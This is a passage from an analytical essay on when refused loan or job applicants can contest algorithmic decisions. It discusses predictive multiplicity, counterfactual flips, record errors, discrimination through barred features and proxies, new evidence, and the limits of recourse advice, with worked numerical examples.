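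### Equally good models that disagree

A model can be perfectly steady and still be only one of many that the lender might have used. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, study cases where models that are almost equally accurate make conflicting predictions about the same people. They start with a baseline model h₀ and collect every model of the same type whose error rate R is at most slightly higher:

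{h : R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + η}.

Here η is the extra error one will tolerate. Researchers often call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

In a small example, 100 people have two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. Only those with exactly one of the features have the outcome of interest. No model based on a weighted sum of the features can classify more than 75 people correctly. Four different models reach 75, and each misclassifies a different group of 25. Any two of them give different predictions for 50 people, and everyone's prediction depends on which of the four the developer picks.

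Marx and colleagues measure "ambiguity", the share of people about whom at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline, and "discrepancy", the largest share whose predictions would change if one other model from the set replaced the baseline. On a data set for predicting whether American defendants would be arrested again, ambiguity was 44 per cent and discrepancy was 17 per cent among models with up to one percentage point more error than the baseline. Across eight such data sets, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 per cent. It can also differ between groups. In predictions of violent crime, it was 72.9 per cent for African-American defendants and 37.2 per cent for white defendants.

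These figures come from an exhaustive search, for each person, for any acceptable model that would change the prediction. When the researchers instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, ambiguity on the re-arrest data fell from 44 to 10 per cent. A person can therefore count as ambiguous because of one model that hardly any developer would have produced. As with flipped inputs, a disagreement that appears in a random sample is better evidence than one found only by searching for it.

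Better accuracy limits multiplicity but does not necessarily reduce it. Two models can disagree only about people whom one of them gets wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + η. That limit is 11 per cent for a baseline with 5 per cent error, but 66 per cent for the re-arrest model, whose error was about 33 per cent. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) points out that developers often gain accuracy by using more complicated models, whose boundaries have more twists that can shift when some detail of training changes. Disagreement may therefore increase even as errors fall. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite.

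### Seventy refusals and thirty approvals

Freiesleben and colleagues use multiplicity to estimate how likely a decision is to be epistemically incorrect. They define the Rashomon set by how a developer produces its models. Each model comes from the same data and the same selection process, and only choices such as the random starting values differ. Their theorem states that, if the applicant's record is accurate,

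P(a randomly drawn model decides wrongly) ≥ min{P(it approves), P(it refuses)}.

Suppose a lender trains 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve her. Only one decision is epistemically correct, so either the 70 or the 30 are wrong. At least 30 per cent of the models are therefore wrong, even if nobody knows which decision is correct. This estimate tends to be too low. If the process would produce approvals and refusals equally often, the minority in a sample of 100 models would average about 46 per cent rather than 50.

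However, the applicant cannot conclude that her own refusal has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The theorem is about drawing models repeatedly, whereas the lender has already drawn one and it refused her. Suppose 1,000 applicants all face the same 70–30 split, and 900 of them deserve refusal and 100 approval. If a separately drawn model decides each case, the expected results are as follows.

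| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Deserve refusal | 630 | 270 |
| Deserve approval | 70 | 30 |

The models make 340 mistakes, or 34 per cent, as the theorem allows. But 270 of these are undeserved approvals, and only 70 of the 700 refusals, or 10 per cent, are wrong. Under other assumptions about how many applicants deserve approval, anywhere from none to all of the refusals could be wrong.

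Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as a ground for reversing a decision unless the lender has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others. That seems too strong for a 70–30 split in favour of refusal. The split does show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to justify a review and supports their recommendation that lenders report the split to applicants. Even when the models agree, a refusal may be wrong, because they were all trained on the same data and can share its faults.

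### Close to the threshold or short of data

Freiesleben and colleagues describe two situations in which models disagree about a decision. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.8 and five models estimate an applicant's probability of repaying as 0.78, 0.79, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.82. Three estimates fall below the threshold and two above it, but all five are close, and she is a borderline case. Now suppose the estimates are 0.35, 0.55, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95. The split is again three to two, but here the data leave her chance of repaying largely unknown.

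How widely the estimates range affects what the lender should do. On a loan of 1,000 with interest of 25 per cent, estimated repayment probabilities from 0.78 to 0.82 mean an expected result between a loss of 25 and a gain of 25, so neither decision is a serious mistake. Estimates from 0.35 to 0.95 mean anything from a loss of about 560 to a gain of about 190, so the lender has good reason to find out more about this applicant before deciding.

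Nearby flips and multiplicity often occur together, because retraining a model usually moves its boundary slightly, which can change the decisions for people close to it. But either can occur without the other. Suppose a model refuses everyone below a threshold on a single feature, and retraining moves that threshold with a standard deviation of 0.01. An applicant 0.05 below the threshold has a flip within 0.1, yet practically every retrained model would refuse her. If the standard deviation is instead 0.2, an applicant 0.15 below the threshold has no flip within 0.1, but about 23 per cent of retrained models would approve her.

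If a lender's model in use refuses the real application and approves the changed one, the lender can learn more from this flip by checking what its other models decide about both applications.

| Other models approving the real application | Other models approving the changed one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | The approval is a quirk of this model |
| 92% | 95% | The refusal is a quirk of this model |
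| 5% | 95% | The models agree that the boundary lies between the two |
| 50% | 50% | The data do not settle either case |

Unlike the flip alone, this test can suggest which of the two decisions is wrong, provided the models do not all make the same error. A result like the one in the second row would give an applicant a strong case.

### Whether arbitrariness wrongs the applicant

An applicant might object to an arbitrary refusal even if she cannot show that it was incorrect. Black and colleagues think multiplicity creates a "crisis in justifiability", because a lender cannot easily explain why someone must accept the model that refused her when an equally accurate one would not have. They distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody has thought about, from random ones, which somebody has decided for a reason to leave to chance. Keeping whichever model the training program happened to produce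 is arbitrary, whereas allocating housing by lottery among equally needy families is random.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not normally wrong anyone. They consider three meanings of "arbitrary". If it means that the decision followed no rule, it does not fit an algorithm, because an algorithm is a set of rules. If it means that the decision was unpredictable, the applicant needs a reason why she was entitled to predict it, such as her reliance on published criteria. They think the most natural meaning is that the decision does not serve the lender's own aims. But applicants have no general right that a lender pursue its aims well, and an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is mostly being foolish. Creel and Hellman make exceptions where other rights are involved, as in criminal justice.

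Creel and Hellman do object when the same arbitrary rule shuts a person out everywhere. The applicant is refused by 70 of the 100 models. If ten lenders each choose a model at random, independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is about 3 per cent. If all ten buy the same randomly chosen model, it is 70 per cent. Creel and Hellman therefore want to make decisions less uniform, including by adding some randomness. If she really is a bad risk, though, this diversity mainly helps her find a lender that will wrongly approve her.

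Black and colleagues side with legal scholars who want protection from arbitrary algorithmic decisions even without such uniformity. They also report an argument by the legal scholar Kim that weakens an individual applicant's case. Kim argues that if no single model is correct, nobody is entitled to the model that would have favoured her, so an employer may pick the least discriminatory of several equally accurate models without treating anyone unfairly.

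The dispute depends on whether a lender owes each applicant a reason for refusing her. A government office deciding on benefits more plausibly has that duty than one small lender among many. But even if the lender owes her a reason, the natural remedy is to decide again on better grounds, which might lead to another refusal.

### Averaging, abstaining and human review

Training many models and following the majority can make decisions less arbitrary. If 30 per cent of possible models would approve an applicant, a single randomly drawn model has a 30 per cent chance of approving her. A majority of 11 such models approves her about 8 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 practically never does. With enough models, her result no longer depends on which ones were drawn, but she is consistently refused whether or not that is correct. If the possible models split evenly on an applicant, adding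 more does not make her result less arbitrary.

Averaging over rewrites did little to make the language models' decisions more consistent. When Priest took the majority decision over three standard rewrites of each complaint, GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 4.1 to 3.6 per cent, which could be chance. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style almost eliminated the small advantage GPT-4o-mini gave to educated-sounding writers, but did not make individual decisions detectably more stable. With Jev, the same plain-style rewriting reversed two of the differences between groups.

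A lender could instead let the model decide only when the alternatives agree, but this can leave many cases undecided. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) notes that abstaining whenever any competing model conflicts makes the abstention rate equal to the ambiguity, which would be 44 per cent for the re-arrest data. In the violent-crime data, the same rule would also send African-American defendants to review about twice as often as white defendants. Abstaining only when a sizeable minority of randomly drawn models disagrees would leave fewer cases undecided.

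Marx and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving the favourable result to people who receive conflicting predictions. This suits decisions where a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval. In lending it could be expensive, because approving all 1,000 applicants in the example above would mean 900 wrong approvals.

Human review helps only if the reviewer has information besides the score. Otherwise the reviewer may pass on the model's arbitrariness or replace it with their own. An institution can test whether reviewers pass it on by showing each one the score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, as *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) does for selective college admissions. If applicants do better when the reviewer sees the more favourable score, the choice of model is still affecting who gets in.

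## Flipped inputs that do support a challenge

A flip supports a challenge when some further fact connects it to the applicant's own case. For example, the changed input may be her true record, or it may differ from her application only in her race. The distance between the two inputs then matters very little. If a clerk typed her yearly income as £3,000 instead of £30,000, the application the lender would have approved differs greatly from the one it refused, but it supports her challenge because it is the one she made.

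### False records

Freiesleben and colleagues prove a theorem about such mistakes. Let x be the applicant's true features and x̃ the lender's record of them. Assume that the model always makes the epistemically correct decision, and that she can prove her true features are x. Then

if d̂(x) ≠ d̂(x̃), the decision she received was epistemically incorrect.

The model refused x̃ but would approve x, and x describes her. Since the model is always right, she deserves approval.

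A nearby flip alone doesn't show whether the refusal or the approval is the mistake. This theorem resolves that by assuming the approval is right. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that the assumption may look strong, but reply that a lender could deny it only by questioning the model it relies on.

That reply isn't quite right, since a lender can trust a model in general and still doubt some of its decisions. The faulty model in the one-feature problem approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75, although only people above 0.5 deserve approval. Suppose the lender recorded an applicant at 0.20 and her true value is 0.30. Correcting the record changes the refusal to an approval, but someone at 0.30 deserves refusal, so the original decision was right by accident.

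She would still have a strong case. The lender would have approved anyone else with a record of 0.30, and it had no doubts about the model until it learned it had misread her file. Unless it has independent evidence against her, it should treat her like everyone else whose record is accurate. So a proven correction that flips the decision is normally enough to overturn the refusal.

However, the correction has to be complete. If the record understates both her income and her debts, correcting only the income might lead to approval, but correcting both might still lead to refusal. The theorem is about all her true features, so the lender may reasonably check the other entries before reversing the decision.

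A borrower who can point to a probable mistake but cannot prove the true figure has grounds for a review. This may apply to a self-employed borrower whose income estimate is uncertain.

### Checking the file

An applicant often doesn't know that her record contains a mistake. She knows what she entered on the form, but the lender also uses its own databases and outside sources such as court judgments. Freiesleben and colleagues mention outdated job details, duplicate entries in a credit history, and public records that belong to someone with the same name.

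Aisha, the home buyer with the wrong debt-to-income ratio, may never receive the counterfactual that would reveal the error. If eight different changes to her application would each have led to approval, and the bank reports one at random, she has a one-in-eight chance of hearing about the ratio. If the bank showed her the file, as Huang and Grote recommend, she could find the error at once, and the bank could rerun the application. Huang and Grote note that such mistakes tend to be random, so no method of choosing a counterfactual will reliably expose them.

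Checking the file also catches mistakes that affect the decision only in combination. If Aisha's record overstated her debts and understated her income, correcting either entry alone might not reverse the refusal. Explanations that change a single entry would not reveal a problem, but she could spot both mistakes by reading the file.

Wachter and colleagues, by contrast, argue that counterfactuals make mistakes easier to find. They point out that an organisation may hold tens of thousands of items about a person and that European law does not oblige it to say which ones influenced a decision. Someone looking for a mistake may therefore have to check every item unless a counterfactual shows her one that mattered.

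The better method depends mostly on the size of the file. The German Credit data have 20 features, and an applicant could check 20 entries in a few minutes. For a model with thousands of inputs, the lender could use flips to sort the list, putting first the entries whose correction would be most likely to change the result. The applicant should still be able to see the rest.

### Barred reasons

A flip can also show that a decision depended on something it should not have. Huang and Grote imagine a job applicant, Kenji, whom an employer's model rejects. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience. The model would also have hired him if he had been white, although the chosen distance measure counts that as a larger change. They argue that Kenji can demand a reversal on the basis of the larger change. In their view, a flip is relevant to a challenge when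 the decision maker is not allowed to use the changed feature and the result is robust enough to trigger a review.

Robustness matters because some systems, such as one of the language models Priest tested, do not always decide identical cases the same way. If such a system changes its decision once after someone changes the name on an application, the change may be due to chance. Submitting both versions several times would help to show whether it was.

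Kenji's argument depends on a rule against using race. Unlike an argument from continuity, it does not require the two applications to be similar overall. He also does not have to show that he would have been a good employee, or that using race made the model's predictions worse.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that in Finland, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man who would have met its criteria if he had been a woman, or if his first language had been Swedish instead of Finnish. The company based the refusal solely on his age, gender, first language and place of residence. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* adds that the company did not assess his own finances. A tribunal found multiple discrimination and imposed a conditional fine of €100,000. According to AlgorithmWatch, the tribunal objected to the discriminatory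 use of statistics in the scoring method. That objection would hold whether or not the man would have repaid.

If changing a barred feature such as sex flips a decision, that is enough to overturn the original decision, but it does not by itself show that the person should have been approved. Suppose a lender's model gives a man 52 points for his finances, gives women 10 extra points, and approves anyone with at least 60. A woman with the same finances would get 62 points, so the man's sex made the difference. The lender then has to decide again without using sex, and if it removes the bonus and keeps the cutoff, it will refuse them both.

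Wachter and colleagues caution that showing that a protected feature influenced a decision does not prove illegal discrimination, because the decision maker may have a justification for using it. Where such a justification is possible, the flip triggers a review of it.

A single flip is also weak evidence of how a model treats a whole group. Huang and Grote point out that a model can perform equally well for different groups and still discriminate against one person. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistical analysis is the best way to uncover systematic bias, and that it is unclear whether explanations of individual decisions can help at all.

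### When a test of one feature finds nothing

If changing a person's recorded race does not flip the decision, race may still have played a part. In the law-school example from Wachter and colleagues, the model predicted a below-average result for a Black student with a grade-point average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. The search for changes that would produce an average prediction returned a grade-point average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 and a change of race to white. Because the search penalises every change, it would alter the student's race only if this helped to raise the prediction. The change of race is therefore evidence that the prediction depended on race, but it does not show that changing race alone would have been enough.

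An explanation that leaves race unchanged is even weaker evidence. Wachter and colleagues stress that it cannot show that race is irrelevant, because a counterfactual describes only some of the factors a decision depends on.

Two barred features can also make a difference together when neither does alone. Huang and Grote give the example of an applicant who would have been selected for an interview if they were a white man, but not if they were only white or only a man. Even a simple scoring model can produce this result. If being white adds three points, being a man adds three, and the applicant is five points short, changing both features would get them an interview but changing only one would not. Someone who tests race and sex separately would wrongly conclude that the model had treated the applicant fairly.

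Sometimes a prohibited reason and a legitimate one are each enough for a refusal. Suppose an employer's model rejects anyone over 60 and anyone without a driving licence. A 62-year-old man without a licence would still be rejected if only his age were changed to 40, or if he only gained a licence. The decision flips only when both change. He has a weak claim to the job because he would have been rejected without the age limit, but he can still object that the employer applied the limit to him.

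American employment law allows challenges based on race or sex. It forbids an employer to let either be "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if other factors also motivated it, according to the statute quoted in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). Checking whether changing only race or sex flips the decision is a stricter test, because it finds only cases in which that feature was decisive.

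### Kyle Behm's personality test

Some flipped inputs support a complaint only when combined with several further facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and applied for low-skill service jobs. His rejection led to a discrimination lawsuit over software that used personality test results. The relevant counterfactual is that he would have been offered an interview if he had not scored badly on the test.

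Huang and Grote find it hard to see how anyone could make his case if this statement were false. That seems right for a claim that he lost the interview because of the test. But the test, like the age limit, could have counted against him without being decisive.

If the statement is true, it shows only that the rejection depended on the test score. Behm would still have to show that he scored badly because of his disorder and that the disorder had little or no bearing on how well he would do the job. He had reports from earlier jobs indicating that it had not affected his performance. The same counterfactual would help Behm but not a candidate with the same disorder and score whose poor mental health had harmed their work in earlier jobs.

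The score alone is therefore a reason to ask questions. Together with a medical history and the job reports, it is a reason for a review, and it could support a reversal if the employer has no evidence that the test predicts performance in these jobs. Behm may also have needed help to connect his disorder to the test, since Huang and Grote suggest that he knew about the disorder but might not have realised it was relevant.

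### Proxies

A lender can delete race from its records and still treat people differently by race, because other features are correlated with it. Huang and Grote mention postcodes in highly segregated areas. If the model has no field for race, an applicant can't use the most direct test for discrimination, which is to change that field and see whether the decision changes. But she can still learn that the model would have approved her at another address.

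That flip is ambiguous, because people in one area may be more likely to default for reasons unrelated to race, such as the closure of a large employer. One test is to compare people of the same race who live in different areas. If address doesn't help predict repayment among them, the lender is probably using it as a substitute for race. If it does help, the result is harder to interpret. An individual applicant can't run this test because it requires data about many borrowers, so a flip on a postcode will usually support a request for review at most.

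Philosophers disagree about when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. The prevailing approaches try to identify the causal effects of race and distinguish among them. In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Hu (2024) argues that these approaches fail and that the answer lies in a constructivist theory of race, according to which race is a product of social arrangements.

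### Changing race "all else equal"

A deeper objection applies to any claim about what would have happened if a person's race had been different. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) consider Nora, whose mortgage application is denied with the explanation that she would have received the loan if she had not been Latina. They argue that nobody can know whether this is true without first knowing what being Latina is and what else about Nora would have been different if she were not.

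Kasirzadeh and Smart describe three main views of race. On the biological view, races are groups that share inherited features. Skeptics hold that races do not exist. Constructivists hold that historical events and political power created racial categories that are still important for understanding and fighting injustice. Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that changing a person's race while keeping everything else the same makes sense only on the biological view, which they consider scientifically outdated. Skeptics think there is nothing to change, and constructivists think race cannot be separated from a person's social position in this way.

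The answer can also depend on what one holds fixed. Suppose Nora's lender has no field for race. If she had not been Latina and everything else in her file had stayed the same, the lender would still have refused her. But if not being Latina would also have meant growing up in a different neighbourhood and going to a different school, the lender might have approved her. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) also describes the difficulty of saying precisely what it means to suppose that only a person's race had been different.

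The objection is much weaker when the flipped input is a recorded field. Anyone with access to the model can change an entry from "Latina" to "white", leave the other entries alone and run the model again. The result shows how the entry affects the model's output, and it does not depend on what race really is. Wachter and colleagues define counterfactual explanations this way, holding all other variables constant and assuming nothing about causes in the world. If a rule forbids this entry from affecting the decision, and changing the entry changes the decision, then the lender broke the rule.

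Kasirzadeh and Smart could answer that a database entry for race is not a person's race. That is true, so even if changing the entry leaves the decision the same, race may still have affected the decision through income, schooling or address.

A study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss, illustrates the difficulty. The university accepted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some departments accepted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Changing only the sex recorded on an application would therefore probably have made little difference on average. But a woman might say that if she had been a man, she would have applied to a different department and got in.

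Researchers often treat the choice of department as one of several separate effects of sex, which they can hold fixed or allow to vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue instead that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society, so researchers cannot remove them and keep sex unchanged. On their view, people need an account of what makes up the social group before they can debate whether a practice treats it fairly.

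If changing a field that the decision maker is not allowed to use would change the decision, that is good evidence that the field affected it. But if the decision would stay the same, that does little to show that a person's race or sex made no difference to what happened to her.

### Flips in a perverse direction

The applicant who asked for 1,344 would have been approved if she had asked for 1,382. If a larger request never makes repayment more likely, the model is wrong about at least one of the two amounts. This gives her stronger grounds for a challenge than the closeness of the two amounts alone, and a calculation like the earlier one shows how much stronger.

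Let a again be the chance that the refusal is wrong and b the chance that the approval is wrong, both judged before anyone compares them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one decision is wrong is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Given that the model has made at least one error, the chance that the refusal is wrong is therefore

a / [1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)].

The table compares this result with the earlier one for two applications that merely deserve the same decision. In both columns, a is 10 per cent.

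| Chance that the approval is wrong (b) | Refusal wrong, if both applications deserve the same decision | Refusal wrong, if the larger request is never the better risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84% | 85% |
| 10% | 50% | 53% |
| 50% | 10% | 18% |
| 80% | 3% | 12% |

When the approval is probably a mistake, an ordinary nearby flip supports the refusal, because at most one of the two decisions can be wrong. A perverse flip never supports the refusal, because both decisions can be wrong at once. The smaller request, which was refused, may deserve approval when the larger one, which was approved, does not. The chance that the refusal is wrong therefore cannot fall below its starting point of 10 per cent, whether or not the errors are independent.

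Even so, the increase is modest when the approval is likely to be a mistake, as is often the case when a search found it. A perverse flip is a good reason for a review, because it proves that something is wrong with the model and the lender cannot defend both decisions. To have the refusal overturned, the applicant also needs evidence that the larger loan would have been a good one. If the lender insists that it would have stood by the larger loan, the applicant can use that statement as the evidence.

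The argument also assumes that the lender uses the same threshold for both amounts, which a lender with fixed costs might not do. Suppose the applicant has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, the interest is 25 per cent of the loan, and handling any loan costs 85. Before the handling cost, the lender can expect to earn 84 on a loan of 1,344 and about 86 on a loan of 1,382, so only the larger loan is worth making. This would be a legitimate and easily explained reason for a strange result. It does not justify the result in the example, because the decision tree predicted only whether applicants were good or bad credit risks.

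Other perverse flips may also have a legitimate explanation. For example, some people with very high incomes have irregular cash flow. An applicant should therefore expect the lender to look for such an explanation during the review.

### Facts missing from the file

A model can process an accurate file correctly and still be wrong about someone because the file omits a relevant fact. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan patient with thalassemia. He learns that the hospital's model would not have placed him at high risk of chronic fatigue if he were not vegan. This suggests that the prediction rests on a link between vegan diets and a lack of iron, a link that does not fit someone with his condition.

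The counterfactual is useful here because it shows which assumption he has to attack. It does not matter whether a vegan diet is close to an ordinary one. His argument depends on the diagnosis and some medical knowledge, without which he would have no reason to find the explanation odd. Huang and Grote concede that this is a lot to expect of a patient.

His argument is also incomplete. Thalassemia is a blood disorder that can cause anemia, and therefore fatigue. The diagnosis removes one reason to expect fatigue but may supply another, so the model's prediction could be right for the wrong reason. Challenges to the reasoning behind a decision often have this weakness. They show that the decision lacks the support it seemed to have, which is enough for a review, but not what the decision should have been.

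Freiesleben and colleagues ask for more than this. They call new information E "overruling evidence" if the correct decision based on the original features X differs from the correct decision based on X and E together. In the notation used so far, a refusal falls to overruling evidence when

P(Y = 1 | X) ≤ τ but P(Y = 1 | X, E) > τ,

where Y = 1 means that the applicant would repay. Their example is a student whose professor suspects her of cheating. She can produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the version history of her document. The suspicion may have been reasonable given the text alone, but a fair professor would take the new evidence into account.

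Unlike a corrected record, overruling evidence does not imply that anyone misread the original features. Its use as grounds for a challenge rests on the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap stated in 1947. The principle requires people to base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. A decision maker that accepts it should reverse a refusal when new evidence moves the probability above the decision maker's threshold.

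In practice, the new probability may be unknown. A lender's model has no input for a letter from a future employer or a history of rent payments, so it cannot calculate their effect. The applicant has to explain why the evidence matters, and Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to lead to a negotiation. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the applicant, since important features may then be missing.

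In most cases, relevant new evidence is enough to trigger a review, while a reversal requires some way to estimate the evidence's effect. The lender might have records of similar borrowers, or the evidence, such as a signed guarantee from a wealthy relative, might be so strong that an exact figure is unnecessary.

### Does more evidence mean fewer mistakes?

Freiesleben and colleagues support their case for overruling evidence with a theorem that, if a decision maker knows the true probabilities, using E as well as X never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This is correct when the threshold is 0.5, but not in general.

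The proof assumes that approving everyone above the threshold τ produces the fewest errors possible. But a lender makes the fewest errors by approving everyone who is more likely than not to repay. A lender with a threshold of 0.7 deliberately accepts more errors because a default costs more than a missed loan. For example, it refuses applicants with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, although refusing them is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

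Suppose a lender uses an approval threshold of 0.7, so a wrong approval costs it 7 units for every 3 that a wrong refusal costs. It approves 100 applicants who look identical, each with a repayment probability of 0.75. New evidence then splits them into 50 people with a probability of 0.9 and 50 with 0.6, and the lender refuses the second group.

| | Wrong approvals | Wrong refusals | All errors | Cost |
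|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new evidence | 25 | 0 | 25 | 175 |
| With the new evidence | 5 | 30 | 35 | 125 |

The share of wrong decisions rises from 25 to 35 per cent, but the lender's cost falls by more than a quarter. Thirty people who would have repaid no longer get a loan.

A corrected version of the theorem counts costs instead of errors. Let a wrong approval cost τ and a wrong refusal cost 1 − τ. For an applicant with repayment probability p, approving has an expected cost of τ(1 − p) and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − τ)p. Approving has the lower expected cost exactly when p is greater than τ, so the threshold rule minimizes the expected cost for each applicant. A lender with more evidence could always ignore the extra evidence and do as well as before, so using it cannot raise the expected cost. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the general result that free evidence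 never lowers expected utility.

The rent records in an earlier example can reduce or increase a lender's expected errors, depending on what the lender decided without them. The records divide 100 people with a repayment probability of 0.8 into sixty with a probability of 0.9 and forty with 0.65. The lender with a threshold of 0.87 had refused everyone, and using the records reduces its expected errors from 80 to 32. The lender with a threshold of about 0.77 had approved everyone, and using the records increases its expected errors from 20 to 32.

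Only refused applicants have a reason to contest, and for them the original theorem is closer to the truth. If the threshold is at least 0.5 and new evidence moves an applicant above it, she is more likely than not to repay, so approving her is less likely to be a mistake than refusing her. Reversing such refusals reduces the expected number of errors as well as the cost. With a lower threshold, reversing a refusal can increase the expected number of errors. A lender with a threshold of 0.3 should approve an applicant whose probability of repaying rises to 0.4, although such approvals will be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

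All of this assumes that the lender interprets the evidence correctly, which is harder when the applicant chooses what to send. An applicant with twelve months of bank statements might submit only the best three. The lender should then estimate how likely she is to repay given that these are her best three months, and that probability may well be below the threshold. The lender can avoid most of this problem by asking for all twelve months before it reverses the refusal.

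## Why a route to approval does not show whether the refusal was correct

A refused applicant may want to know both whether the lender misjudged her and how she can get the loan. A counterfactual explanation can show her how to get the loan without showing whether the refusal was wrong. Four mortgage applicants to the same lender illustrate this. The lender's model is sound, and a refusal counts as wrong if the applicant's true features would have warranted approval.

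| | A change within her power would lead to approval | No change within her power would |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal correct | Beth's debts are too high for her income, and her file is accurate. She could put down another £8,000. | Clara went bankrupt last year, and her file is accurate. |
| Refusal wrong | Aisha's debts are low enough, but her file overstates them. She could put down another £8,000. | Dana has never been bankrupt, but her file contains the bankruptcy of someone with the same name. |

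The lender could truthfully tell both Beth and Aisha that a deposit £8,000 larger would have been enough. It could tell both Clara and Dana that it would have approved them without the bankruptcy. Neither explanation shows which of the two women the lender misjudged. Dana can demand a correction, but she would then be contesting the decision, because her own situation would not change.

Ease of recourse may still be loosely related in practice to whether the refusal was correct. Suppose a lender's estimates have a standard error of five percentage points, and nothing else is known about the applicants. If the threshold is 0.80, an applicant with an estimate of 0.78 has about a 34 per cent chance that their true value is above it, while an applicant with an estimate of 0.60 has practically none. The first applicant will often need the smaller change too. But the difficulty of a change also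 depends on the applicant's circumstances. Someone with rich parents can find £8,000 more easily than someone without, and that does not make the refusal any more doubtful.

### What following the advice can concede

Recourse is valuable whether or not the lender made a mistake, so Beth has as much use for it as Aisha does. Huang and Grote report an argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) that people need recourse to plan their lives, because they can pursue long-term goals only if the institutions around them are regular, understandable and open to correction.

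Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse broadly, as "the systematic process of reversing unfavorable decisions by algorithms and bureaucracies" (quoted in Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, *Algorithmic Recourse*, 2020). This could include a successful appeal, but the methods computer scientists have built nearly always identify changes for the applicant to make in her own circumstances. They take the model's decision about her present situation as given.

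If Aisha follows such advice, she gets her mortgage and nobody rechecks her debts. She has tied up £8,000 to make up for a clerk's error, and the error is still in her file the next time she applies.

The same can happen when a decision relies on a barred reason. The lender in an earlier example, which gave women 10 extra points, could truthfully tell the man it refused that earning more would get him approved. But he would need finances worth 60 points to reach its cutoff, while a woman would need only 50. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that explanations built around the easiest changes can hide that a decision depended largely on race or another fixed trait. Worse, people may come to believe that the result was within their control.

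König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, describe someone refused entry to an event because a model predicted a high risk of Covid, partly from a spurious association with the person's country of origin. Advice to get vaccinated might be good for this person's health and might even get them admitted. But to contest the refusal, the person would need to learn that a different country of origin would have lowered the prediction. König and colleagues conclude that an explanation meant for contesting a decision has to be faithful to the model, while advice has to be faithful to how the world works.

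An applicant can take the route to approval and also contest the refusal. Aisha could pay the larger deposit to avoid losing the house and still insist that the bank correct her file, but only if she knows about the error.

### From a changed entry to a changed situation

A counterfactual changes an entry in an applicant's file, but the applicant has to change something in her life, and that may alter several entries. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a lender that adds a person's annual salary to five times her bank balance and approves at $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. According to the counterfactuals, she needs a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

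But suppose people in her position save 30 per cent of their salary. A raise of $10,000 then adds $3,000 to her balance, and 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 is exactly 225,000, so the raise in the counterfactual was two and a half times what she needed.

A counterfactual can also list too few conditions for approval. Barocas and colleagues consider a lender that looks at income and length of employment. An applicant told only to earn more might move to a better-paid job, which resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender might refuse her again. If she had waited for a raise in her old job, both figures would have risen.

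According to Karimi and colleagues, advice taken straight from counterfactuals assumes that a person can turn the difference between the two inputs directly into actions. This holds only if the features she changes do not affect any others, or if she somehow keeps the others fixed. Such advice also assumes that a larger distance always means more effort. Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of inputs. Their method works out what each action would do to all the features, keeps the actions that lead to approval, and recommends the one that takes the least effort. This should give better advice, but the method takes the lender's model as fixed, so it does not test whether the refusal was right.

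Barocas and colleagues point out several other ways for advice to fail:

- Time matters. If an applicant needs either £5,000 more income or six more months in her job, and the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she may as well just wait.
- More is not always better. A model might favour people who have been in their job for two to four years over those who have stayed for five, so an applicant could overshoot.
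- Approval is not one thing. A careful borrower may learn how to qualify for a loan at a high interest rate when she would accept only a low one.

These are defects in the advice, and a lender could be guilty of all of them after a perfectly correct refusal.

### Changing the prediction but not the fact

Some changes lead to approval without making the person any better suited to it. Researchers call this gaming, as opposed to improvement, which changes the real outcome that the model predicts. The applicant who asked for 1,344 would have gamed the model by asking for 1,382 instead.

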